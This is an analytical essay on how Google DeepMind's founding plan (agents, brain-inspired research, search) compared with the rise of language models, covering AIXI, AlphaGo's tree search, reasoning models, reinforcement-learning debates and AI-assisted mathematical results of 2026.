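Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*, as a better network for translation. Earlier language networks read a passage one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer processes all the words of a training passage together, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations at once. This made it practical to train far larger models on far more text.

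OpenAI had already seen a hint that a network trained only to predict text could learn to do other things. Earlier in 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues there had trained an older kind of network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that one unit in it tracked whether a review was favourable. OpenAI switched to transformers for its first GPT model in 2018 and then built larger versions. GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion parameters.

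GPT-3 changed many researchers' minds because it could take on a new task from a few examples typed into its input, with no further training. This made it general in a way that DeepMind's game-playing agents were not, though it was unreliable. Given some solved sums, it added two-digit numbers without error and got about 80% of three-digit sums right, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones.

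DeepMind came to language models late, partly because of its convictions. Its original business plan listed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" among mistaken but influential hypotheses, according to *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of the laboratory that draws on almost three years of meetings with Hassabis. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the book, quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer concludes that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while.

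The dates fit that judgement, although the delay was short. DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, a year and a half after GPT-3, and published the Chinchilla results the following March. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, DeepMind knew better than anyone else how to scale a language model, but it had no comparable product.

ChatGPT was a descendant of GPT-3 with an extra stage of training. People compared pairs of answers, a second network learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards answers that the second network scored highly. Legg had helped to develop this method as a co-author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind that tested the idea on Atari games and simulated robots. So the original roadmap contributed something to the system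 that overtook it. Reinforcement learning made a model trained on text more useful and better behaved, although nearly all of ChatGPT's knowledge came from predicting text.

Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn, according to passages quoted in *Book review*.

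In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, whose researchers had helped invent the transformer. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *Google DeepMind* that Hassabis would lead development of the company's most capable general systems. Jeff Dean, a veteran Google engineer who became its chief scientist, would help direct the most critical projects, beginning with "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", which handle images and sound as well as text. The series became Gemini, first released that December. Hassabis told Patel that the first version had used about as much computing power as people believed GPT-4 had used, or slightly more.

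Thirteen years after the founders started the laboratory, its main project was a scaled transformer trained largely to predict the next token. Hassabis put about half of the laboratory's effort into scaling and half into inventing new methods, including planning and search, older interests of the laboratory that he believed language models still needed. When Patel asked whether AGI could come from reinforcement learning alone, Hassabis saw no theoretical reason why not, but said that "by far the quickest way" was to begin with the knowledge people had already put on the web.

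### What Hassabis had not expected

In the same conversation, Hassabis called large models "almost unreasonably effective for what they are" and said they had clearly acquired some form of concepts and abstractions. Five or more years earlier, he said, he would have told Patel that this might need another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps one closer to how the brain works. He still thought a breakthrough might be necessary for neat, explicit concepts of the kind a person can state and manipulate. Even so, he had conceded a lot, given what he had hoped in 2010 to learn from the brain.

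His second surprise was about grounding, the connection between symbols and the things they stand for. He told Mallaby why he had once doubted that language could supply it. An AI system of the 1990s might store the statement that a dog has legs, but it could not match the word "legs" to the right part of a picture. Hassabis was also thinking of a school of neuroscience which holds that nobody can properly perceive a world without acting in it. He used to ask himself how much a machine would know if it had read all of Wikipedia. He thought it would know a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass will smash, and it could have no idea how heavy the glass would feel. DeepMind had therefore put its agents in games and simulations, where they could act and see what happened. He now called grounding "the first thing I misjudged".

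Hassabis has offered two explanations for where the grounding comes from. One is that the people who rate a model's answers have lived in the physical world, so they pass on some of what they know about it through their ratings. The other, which he gave to Patel, is that language may contain more grounding than linguists had thought.

The second explanation is much stronger. GPT-3 had no training on human ratings, yet it scored about 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with questions such as which of two ways to do a household job would work. People score about 95%, and guessing gives 50%. OpenAI warned that some of the questions might have been in the training text, so the exact score is doubtful. Even so, a model trained only on text did far better than chance on the kind of question Hassabis had thought it could not learn to answer that way. Ratings may have refined this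 knowledge, but they cannot have been its main source. His example of weight has held up better, because no test of this kind shows that a model has anything like the sensation of lifting a glass.

The other misjudgement he described to Mallaby was about how much information it takes to capture human behaviour. He would once have guessed that the variety of possible behaviour was practically unlimited, perhaps 10^50 bits. The internet holds roughly fourteen trillion words, a little over 10^13, and that seems to be enough to capture most of it. He said he would have expected a model trained on all those words to be "pathetic".

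The comparison is loose, because the number of words in a sample is not the number of behaviours it describes. A learner can also generalise beyond its examples, as a chess player who studies a few thousand games can learn to handle positions that occur in none of them. The success of language models does show that people's behaviour has enough common structure for a network to learn it from about 10^13 words. This is remarkable, and nobody could have established it in 2010 by studying the brain, because it required collecting the text and training the network.

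When Patel asked whether he had expected in 2010 that progress would depend mainly on spending billions of dollars on models, Hassabis answered, "We thought that actually". He said Legg had always thought in terms of curves of computing power, and that the founders had bet on general methods that learn rather than the hand-written rules that had made earlier AI projects too rigid. They settled on deep learning, reinforcement learning and search because all three were general and would improve with scale. He said the direction was right, though they could not have predicted every development.

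This is fair but incomplete. The founders did reject hand-written knowledge when it still had defenders, and language models are an extreme case of learning without it. But other neural network researchers made the same choice, so it does not distinguish DeepMind's plan from theirs. Agents and the brain did distinguish it, and those are the parts where Hassabis says he was surprised. He also told Patel that DeepMind had published early work on attention, though it was less elegant than the transformer. That shows the laboratory had many of the right components within reach, but not that anyone there expected them, applied to text, to become the main route.

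### Do language models fit Legg's thesis?

Legg has made a stronger claim for his own foresight. In the 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel pointed out that Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis had discussed text compression as a test of intelligence, and that this was basically how language models are trained. Legg replied that what had happened was "very aligned with what I wrote about in my thesis". He was referring to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, and the theory of prediction it is based on.

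That theory is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s. It predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far. A program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, so short programs count for much more than long ones.

Suppose the data are 01010101 and only two programs fit. One is 20 bits long and alternates forever. The other is 30 bits long and switches to all zeros after the eighth digit, so they first disagree about the tenth digit. The first program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the second, so the predictor is about 99.9% sure that the alternation will continue. As more data arrive, programs that predicted wrongly are dropped. Solomonoff proved that if any program generates the data, the length of the shortest such program limits the method's total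 error. In that sense, the method learns from very few examples.

AIXI turns the predictor into an agent. At step *t* it chooses the action

aₜ = arg max over aₜ of Σ(xₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each *x* is what the agent perceives after an action, including a reward *r*. The last sum is Solomonoff's predictor, which measures how likely a future is by adding up the weights of all programs *q* that would produce that whole series of perceptions in response to the agent's actions. The square brackets hold the total reward in that future, up to a final step *m*. The alternating maximums and sums are a search. The agent considers every action, averages over everything that might happen next, assumes it will then choose its best action, averages again, and so on to the end. It then takes the first step of the best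 plan.

So the agent consists of a predictor, a search and a reward. Legg told Patel that once someone has "a fantastically good sequence predictor", the rest is "just sort of another step", because much of the problem is already solved. He thought large language models were such predictors and that researchers would now extend them into powerful agents.

Legg conceded that no computer can run AIXI, since it would have to consider infinitely many programs and cannot in general know which of them will ever produce an answer. He also conceded a gap in his thesis's definition of intelligence, which scores an agent across all possible environments and gives more weight to simple ones. How simple an environment is depends on the computer, or reference machine, that one imagines running the programs, so different machines give different scores, and none is the correct choice. Legg responded by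 giving up the search for a neutral standard and taking human intelligence in a human world as the reference, which is also how he came to define AGI by what people can typically do.

The compression test comes from related ideas. A good predictor can shrink a file by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. If the model gave "smashed" a probability of one in two, the word takes one bit, and at one in eight it takes three. Someone with a copy of the model can reverse the process and recover the text exactly. Apart from units, the number of bits equals the loss used in training, so a language model that improves at prediction also improves at compression.

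The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed the test in 1999 as an alternative to the Turing test, and Legg and Hutter discussed it in their survey of ways to measure machine intelligence. Mahoney reasoned that a program that can fill in missing words as well as a person must know much of what the person knows. The best programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people seemed to need about 1. In 2006 Hutter set up a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia.

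Fifteen years after the thesis, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter, ran a version of the test on Chinchilla in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). The model compressed the first billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Its result is about 0.66 bits per character, comfortably below the human figure. Chinchilla also compressed data unlike what it was mainly trained on. It reduced small pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

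These results are good evidence that a text predictor picks up patterns that hold outside text, as an approximation to Solomonoff's method should. The Wikipedia figure needs correcting, because Wikipedia was part of Chinchilla's training data and the model had probably seen much of the file. A fair comparison would also include the size of the decompression program, as Hutter's prize does. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 billion bytes, so including the model makes the "compressed" file 140 times as large as the original, as Delétang and colleagues themselves reported. The model's size matters less if it will go on to compress thousands of other files, but it means that Chinchilla was nothing like the short programs that get the most weight in Solomonoff's theory.

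Language models differ from the theory in two other ways. Solomonoff induction needs very little data, whereas language models are trained on trillions of tokens. And AIXI's predictor works out what will happen if the agent takes some action, while a language model learns to predict what people tend to write next. These skills overlap, because people write a lot about the consequences of actions, but they are still different. Showing that learning to predict text could lead to predicting the consequences of actions took more than "just another step" in the theory.

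A more serious problem for Legg's claim is that his theory would fit almost any successful predictor. If DeepMind had reached general intelligence with a brain-like network that watched video, or with an agent that learned to predict a simulated world, he could have cited the same pages of his thesis. Solomonoff's method is not specific to transformers, the internet or text, so a researcher who fully accepted it in 2010 would still not have known what to build.

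People at DeepMind knew the theory behind AIXI from the beginning, but it did not lead them to build a GPT first. Of AIXI's three parts, the early laboratory chose to work hardest on reward and search rather than prediction. DQN did not predict what would appear on the screen next. Legg's colleagues also knew how an agent based on prediction might look in practice, because Joel Veness and David Silver, who both later worked on DQN, had helped write *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). The paper's agent combined a method borrowed from data compression with search, and learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a cut-down version of Pac-Man.

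That choice made sense in 2010. When Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, and two colleagues trained a network to predict text in 2011, training took days on the best hardware they had, and the network produced loosely grammatical nonsense. Games gave clearer results for less money. The case for the choice was much weaker by 2018. The transformer existed, Google owned DeepMind and had enough computers to train a large transformer, and OpenAI had started to publish results. Anyone who believed that a superb predictor was most of the way to AGI should have been the first to try training one at scale.

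Legg deserves some credit. Many serious researchers dismissed next-word prediction as mimicry, and DeepMind's own business plan rejected a closely related idea. Legg had a principled reason to think that prediction was most of the problem, and he published it twelve years before GPT-3. That reasoning helped him understand what language models were once they arrived. His 2009 guess that machine learning would supply a substitute for the cortex is closer to a forecast of what happened than anything in AIXI. But the thesis did not predict that scaled language models would be the main route, and Legg claimed only that events were aligned with it.

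### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, responsible for Gemini and frontier research, and now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Jeff Dean announced on the same day that he was leaving to start a company. Google told Axios that the two moves were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

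In their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as Hassabis's choice. He wanted time to "focus on the big picture" now that AGI seemed near, and to do more at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he also leads. Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu had been in charge of Gemini "for a while". Albergotti gives a similar account in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (2026). Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told him that nobody had pushed Hassabis out, and that he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive. Events a year earlier support this version. Pichai had already made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in June 2025, and Kavukcuoglu was to move from London to California, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). The Information concluded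 that the new titles did not mean much because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory in practice.

Three DeepMind engineers saw it differently. They told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. They connected the change with a year in which Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates and several leading researchers left for rivals. The engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding. One said that Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its competitors moved ahead. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside* summarises a report, sourced to a dozen people familiar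 with the company, that control had moved to California and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had gained influence. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, compares the two stories and observes that they "do not quite agree".

Both accounts may be partly true. Hassabis could have been glad to hand over work he did not enjoy, and Google glad to have someone closer to headquarters doing it. The accounts rely mostly on unnamed sources, and the company and its unhappy employees each have an interest in their own version.

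Only one of the published explanations has much to do with the original roadmap. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription business, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that Google needed to catch up on coding, whereas Hassabis thought other research, such as world models, mattered more to his long-term goal. A world model is a system's internal means of predicting what will happen next, including after its own actions. Shipper is an outsider, and his remark is about which work was most urgent for Google in 2026. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that agents and brain-inspired research are a poor way to reach AGI, because a company can fall behind on coding by choosing its priorities badly. Kavukcuoglu, to whom Google handed the laboratory, was also not an opponent of the old programme. He had been at DeepMind for 13 years, started its deep learning team, and was one of the leaders of the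 work on DQN.

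## Did planning have to be added to language models, as the founders said?

Even after language models became Google DeepMind's main project, Legg and Hassabis kept saying that prediction alone would not be enough. Legg put it more strongly, telling Patel in 2023 that language models mimic and blend the human ingenuity in their data, for example when they write Harry Potter in the style of a Kanye West rap. He argued that real creativity means searching through possibilities for "hidden gems", and he did not expect systems to "truly step beyond their training data" until they had powerful search.

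Hassabis told Patel in 2024 that better predictors were necessary for AGI but probably not sufficient. DeepMind was working on "AlphaZero-like planning mechanisms" that would use a large model to plan towards goals. He expected the final system to need "additional planning search on top".

Both men were talking about planning, search and tree search at once. Planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences in advance. Search is one way to plan, in which a system generates and evaluates many possible continuations before choosing one. Tree search, the method used in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, is one organised form of search. A language model might therefore be bad at planning, as they said, and get much better at it without tree search.

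### The imagination study

Hassabis had been interested in planning since his doctorate. *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007), the study behind that interest, tested five men whose amnesia came from damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Each was matched with two healthy men of similar age, education and IQ. An experimenter asked each man to invent a scene rather than recall one, such as lying on a tropical beach, and to describe it in as much detail as he could. Seven of the ten scenes were ordinary settings, such as a pub or a forest, and three were events that might happen in the man's own future, such as a Christmas.

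The patients' imagined scenes averaged 27.5 on a scale of richness from 0 to 60, and the healthy men's averaged 45.1. The patients' scenes tended to be fragmented, "a collection of separate images". On a measure of how well the scene held together in space, the patients averaged 0.1 and the healthy men 3.7. Yet the patients felt about as present in their scenes as the healthy men did, and their language and general knowledge were intact. One patient tried again with photographs, sounds and smells, and did no better. Hassabis and colleagues suggested that the hippocampus supplies the spatial setting that holds together the details of both imagined and remembered scenes.

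The difference was large, but the study was small, and the main scorer knew which men were patients. A second scorer, who didn't know, rechecked two of the fifteen. One patient, P01, imagined scenes normally. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) followed this up with a similar patient, Jon. Both men had lost half the volume of each hippocampus, but the remaining tissue was still active in brain scans, which may explain why P01 did well. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports another exception and describes a rival theory that people imagine the future by recombining details of their past.

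A later result matters more for AI. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) asked patients with hippocampal damage how events might have gone differently, using tasks that did not depend on personal memories. The patients did about as well as healthy people. So a person can do much "what if" reasoning without being able to picture a coherent scene. This reasoning seems closer than picturing scenes to what a language model needs to write a proof or a program.

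In their 2017 review of neuroscience and AI, Hassabis and colleagues connected the imagination study to planning. DQN, DeepMind's Atari player, chose actions directly from what was on the screen, whereas people can first try an action out in an internal model. Rats may do something similar. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus resembles the activity seen when it later runs down the available paths. Hassabis and colleagues wanted machines to learn such internal models from experience and to plan as people do, moving between distant goals and the small steps toward them.

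They also credited tree search with a key role in AlphaGo, but did not claim it came from the brain. Hassabis told Patel that our brains are "not built for doing Monte Carlo tree search". He had learned about search from games almost twenty years before the imagination study. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he recalled learning how chess programs work from a book on chess computers when he was 11 or 12, and using the same principles to write a program that played Othello.

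Brain research was therefore a weak source for this part of the plan. It gave Hassabis a good reason to think that general intelligence needs some way to simulate things that have not happened, but no method for doing so. Evidence from five patients also cannot show whether a machine trained on text needs such a method.

### How AlphaGo looks ahead

Go has about 10^170 possible board positions, so no program can check them all. According to Google DeepMind's page *AlphaGo*, the system narrows the choice with two networks, a policy network that suggests moves and a value network that predicts the winner. AlphaGo learned first from thousands of expert games and then by playing against versions of itself.

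Its successor AlphaGo Zero used one network for both jobs and no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the search precisely. The program runs many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

P(a) is the probability that the network gives the move before searching. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions it has led to, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The second term, weighted by the constant *c*, is a bonus for exploring, which is large for moves with a high P or few visits. Suppose that *c* is 1 and the search has run 36 simulations from a position with three sensible moves.

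| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 28 | 0.09 | 0.145 | 0.235 |
| B | 0.26 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.173 | 0.223 |
| C | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

The next simulation tries C, although the network gave it only a 4% chance. The network then evaluates the position after C. If the result is +0.30, C's total rises to about 0.42, and the following simulations explore the replies to C. If the result is −0.30, C's total drops to about −0.18 and the search returns to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. The name Monte Carlo tree search comes from older versions, which evaluated a position by playing random games from it to the end.

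AlphaGo Zero also learned from its own searches. As it played against itself, it trained its network to predict both the winner and the moves the search chose. Those moves were usually better than the ones the network proposed without search, so the network improved, which made the next search stronger. It started from random play, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

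Silver and colleagues also measured how much search helped during play. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. But the network alone was still almost as strong as the first AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion, because it had learned much of what the searches discovered during training.

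*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, under the name AlphaZero. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program, AlphaZero won 28 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Hassabis used this comparison to explain his forecast to Patel. He said that a program with a better model of the game needs less search, and that a human champion probably considers only a few hundred moves. If that is right, a good enough language model might need very little search, which weakens the case for adding AlphaZero-style planning to it.

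Legg's main example was move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee, in March 2016. Google estimated the chance of a person playing it at 1 in 10,000. By Legg's account, AlphaGo rated the move as unlikely but plausible, then found through search that it was very good. Hassabis told Fridman that the move showed the second of three levels of creativity. The lowest is interpolation, such as drawing an average cat after seeing millions of cats. The second is extrapolation, which goes beyond the examples. The highest is invention, which would mean coming up with a game as good as Go.

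Move 37 shows that a machine can find a strong idea that people had overlooked. It doesn't show that search deserves all the credit, because AlphaGo had also learned from playing itself. An experiment with AlphaGo Zero suggests that this learning mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues trained a copy of its network on human games. The copy was better at predicting professionals' moves (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught player beat it within a day of training. Lee's own move 78, which helped him win the fourth game, was just as improbable as move 37 by Google's estimate, and he found it without examining tens of thousands of positions.

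### What OpenAI and DeepSeek added

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had already found that language models do better when they work step by step, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's report on o1, tested it on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74%, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model at the time, solved 12%. o1's scores rose with more training and with more time to work on each problem.

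OpenAI kept its method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek's researchers took a model trained to predict text and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. Answers on the AIME, a math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the program only had to compare two numbers. For coding problems, it ran tests on the model's code.

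The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the training scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer therefore scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. Training then makes every token of the correct answer slightly more probable and every token of the wrong answers slightly less probable, without anyone having to judge the individual steps.

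This first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME during training, and scored 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Its written reasoning also grew much longer, and it more often went back to check an earlier step or try another approach, though nobody had given it examples of how to do this.

DeepSeek's researchers had also tried AlphaGo's method and reported that it failed. They divided solutions into steps and searched a tree of possible steps, using a second network to judge how promising each one was. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, but a piece of text can continue in vastly more ways. When the researchers limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The judging network was also hard to train. AlphaGo Zero could learn to judge a half-finished game because it played millions of games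 and each one ended with a winner, but learning whether half an argument is going well is much harder. DeepSeek concluded that tree search could help a finished model answer questions, but that using it to improve the model over and over, as AlphaGo Zero had done, remained a major challenge.

One laboratory's failure does not prove that the method cannot work, but R1-Zero's scores show that a language model could make a very large gain without it. When a model tries an approach, abandons it and starts another, it does part of what a search does. It has no tree or formula for choosing the next branch, but has learned from rewards when to abandon an approach.

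Legg described something close to this a year before o1 came out. He told Patel that a language model was "blurting out the first thing", and that it needed to reason step by step and use its model of the world to work out where each option would lead. He was talking about how to make AI behave ethically, but the description fits reasoning models well. The idea was not his alone, since Wei's paper was already well known.

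### Two Mathematical Olympiads

DeepMind's AlphaProof came closest to what Hassabis had forecast. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm and search, and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. This makes mathematics more like Go, because the possible proof steps are the moves and a complete proof that passes Lean's check is a win.

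In July 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry problems, together attempted that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six very hard problems for school students. Google DeepMind reported the result in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). A year later the company entered Gemini Deep Think, a version of its general language model that spends longer on hard problems. Thang Luong and Edward Lockhart reported its result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

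| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points out of 42 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) |
| Language | formal; people translated the problems | ordinary language throughout |
| Time | up to three days for one problem | within the contest's time limit |

Deep Think follows several lines of reasoning at once and combines them before answering, a technique Google calls "parallel thinking". Google also trained it with new reinforcement learning methods on proofs and other multi-step problems.

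Hassabis has described this result differently. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says that Deep Think translated each problem into a formal language and worked on it until it had a verifiably correct proof. That sounds like AlphaProof. Luong and Lockhart, writing just after the contest, said that Deep Think had worked in natural language from beginning to end, and contrasted this with the year before. Their account is more reliable. The difference matters because Hassabis's version would make the gold medal a success for the kind of system he had forecast.

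The two results are not a controlled comparison, since the problems were different and Deep Think used a newer language model. But they show that a language model could reach this level without a formal language or a search like AlphaZero's. Hassabis was right that Google would have to add something to the language model, and parallel thinking is a kind of search in the broad sense. But the addition resembled AlphaZero much less than he had expected. Explicit tree search has proved most useful in formal mathematics, where there are clear moves and a reliable way to check results. AlphaProof's proofs could also be checked without anyone reading them, unlike Deep Think's.

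### Did reinforcement learning add any ability?

Reinforcement learning fits the founders' forecast much better than tree search does, although some researchers doubt that it taught language models anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University raised this doubt in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was correct. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had many attempts, sometimes hundreds.

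An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves an easy problem on 30% of its attempts and a hard one on 2%, while the trained model solves the easy one on 95% and the hard one never. With one attempt at each, the original model averages 16% and the trained model about 48%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model is almost certain to solve both, because its chance of missing the hard one every time is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%. The trained model still solves only the easy one. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the model more likely to give solutions it could already produce, but had also made it lose some rarer ones.

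Xumeng Wen and colleagues questioned the measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). If there are only 1,000 possible answers, hundreds of attempts will include some that are right by luck. When Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. They found that the trained model could do some tasks that the original model failed at every attempt.

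Whether training adds abilities or only draws out existing ones probably depends on the training. Short training on familiar kinds of problem mainly makes good answers more frequent, while long training on unfamiliar kinds can add abilities. But the distinction becomes less meaningful as the number of attempts grows. A program that plays Go at random has a tiny chance of playing a perfect game, and nobody would say that AlphaZero's training only drew out what the random player could already do. More frequent good answers are also useful in practice, because a person who cannot tell which of 256 answers is correct gains a great deal from a model that is usually right the first time.

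The founders were right about reinforcement learning. It did the most to turn text predictors into systems that could work through hard problems. But it depended on the text predictor, because a model that never finds a correct answer never gets a reward. DQN had this problem with Montezuma's Revenge. Training on human text makes correct answers frequent enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

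David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of temporal-difference learning, think AI should now rely much less on human text. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that laboratories have nearly used up the best human data, and that this data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. A system that imitates human reasoning also copies its mistakes. A system trained thousands of years ago might have explained the physical world by spirits. Rewards based on a person's opinion of a plan have a similar limit, because the person may not recognise a better idea. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to learn over long periods from the measurable effects of their actions. Their best example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

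AlphaProof and the reasoning models support a large part of this argument, but they learned from problems whose answers are easy to check. A company that wants an agent to improve people's health or education has to choose what to measure and may wait years for the result. Hassabis told Patel that DeepMind had used games partly because their rewards are easy to specify, and that finding the right reward for a real-world problem can be much harder.

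Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build a system that learns from its own experience without human data. TechCrunch reported in April 2026 that the company had raised $1.1 billion. Its approach is closer to the original roadmap than Gemini's is, and it should test whether reinforcement learning can work without a language model. Hassabis doubted in 2024 that this would be the quickest route.

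### Beyond the training data

Legg's claim was about discovery, so exams are a poor test of it. A better test is AlphaEvolve, a system that Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Gemini models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for about three quarters and improved on it for about a fifth. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. This is close to what Legg described, because a language model made the suggestions and a powerful search took them past anything in its training data. However, AlphaEvolve searched by selecting among many programs,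 while AlphaGo searched a tree.

The results of 2026 went much further. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

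No training data contained these answers, so AI systems now do go beyond their training data. Whether they needed "powerful search" to do so depends on what Legg meant by the phrase. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Legg never proposed blind search, however; his example was a search guided by a network's estimates of what was plausible. If he meant any process of trying out ideas and discarding the bad ones, these results are consistent with his claim, but almost any system that solves a hard problem does some of that, so the claim was never likely to be proved wrong. If he meant an explicit search like AlphaGo's, neither a finished proof nor a counterexample can show that the system used one, and the evidence from DeepSeek and Deep Think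 suggests that it didn't have to.

Hassabis has a higher standard for creativity. In the conversation with Manyika, he said that AI systems could solve hard problems but could not yet come up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis. He proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1910 to see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The proofs of 2026 do not meet that standard, because people had already asked the questions. In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that perhaps the hardest challenge for AI was to build an agent that could plan at several levels, be truly creative, and solve problems that "currently elude even the human mind". AI has now done the last of these several times in mathematics, including with the proofs of 2026.

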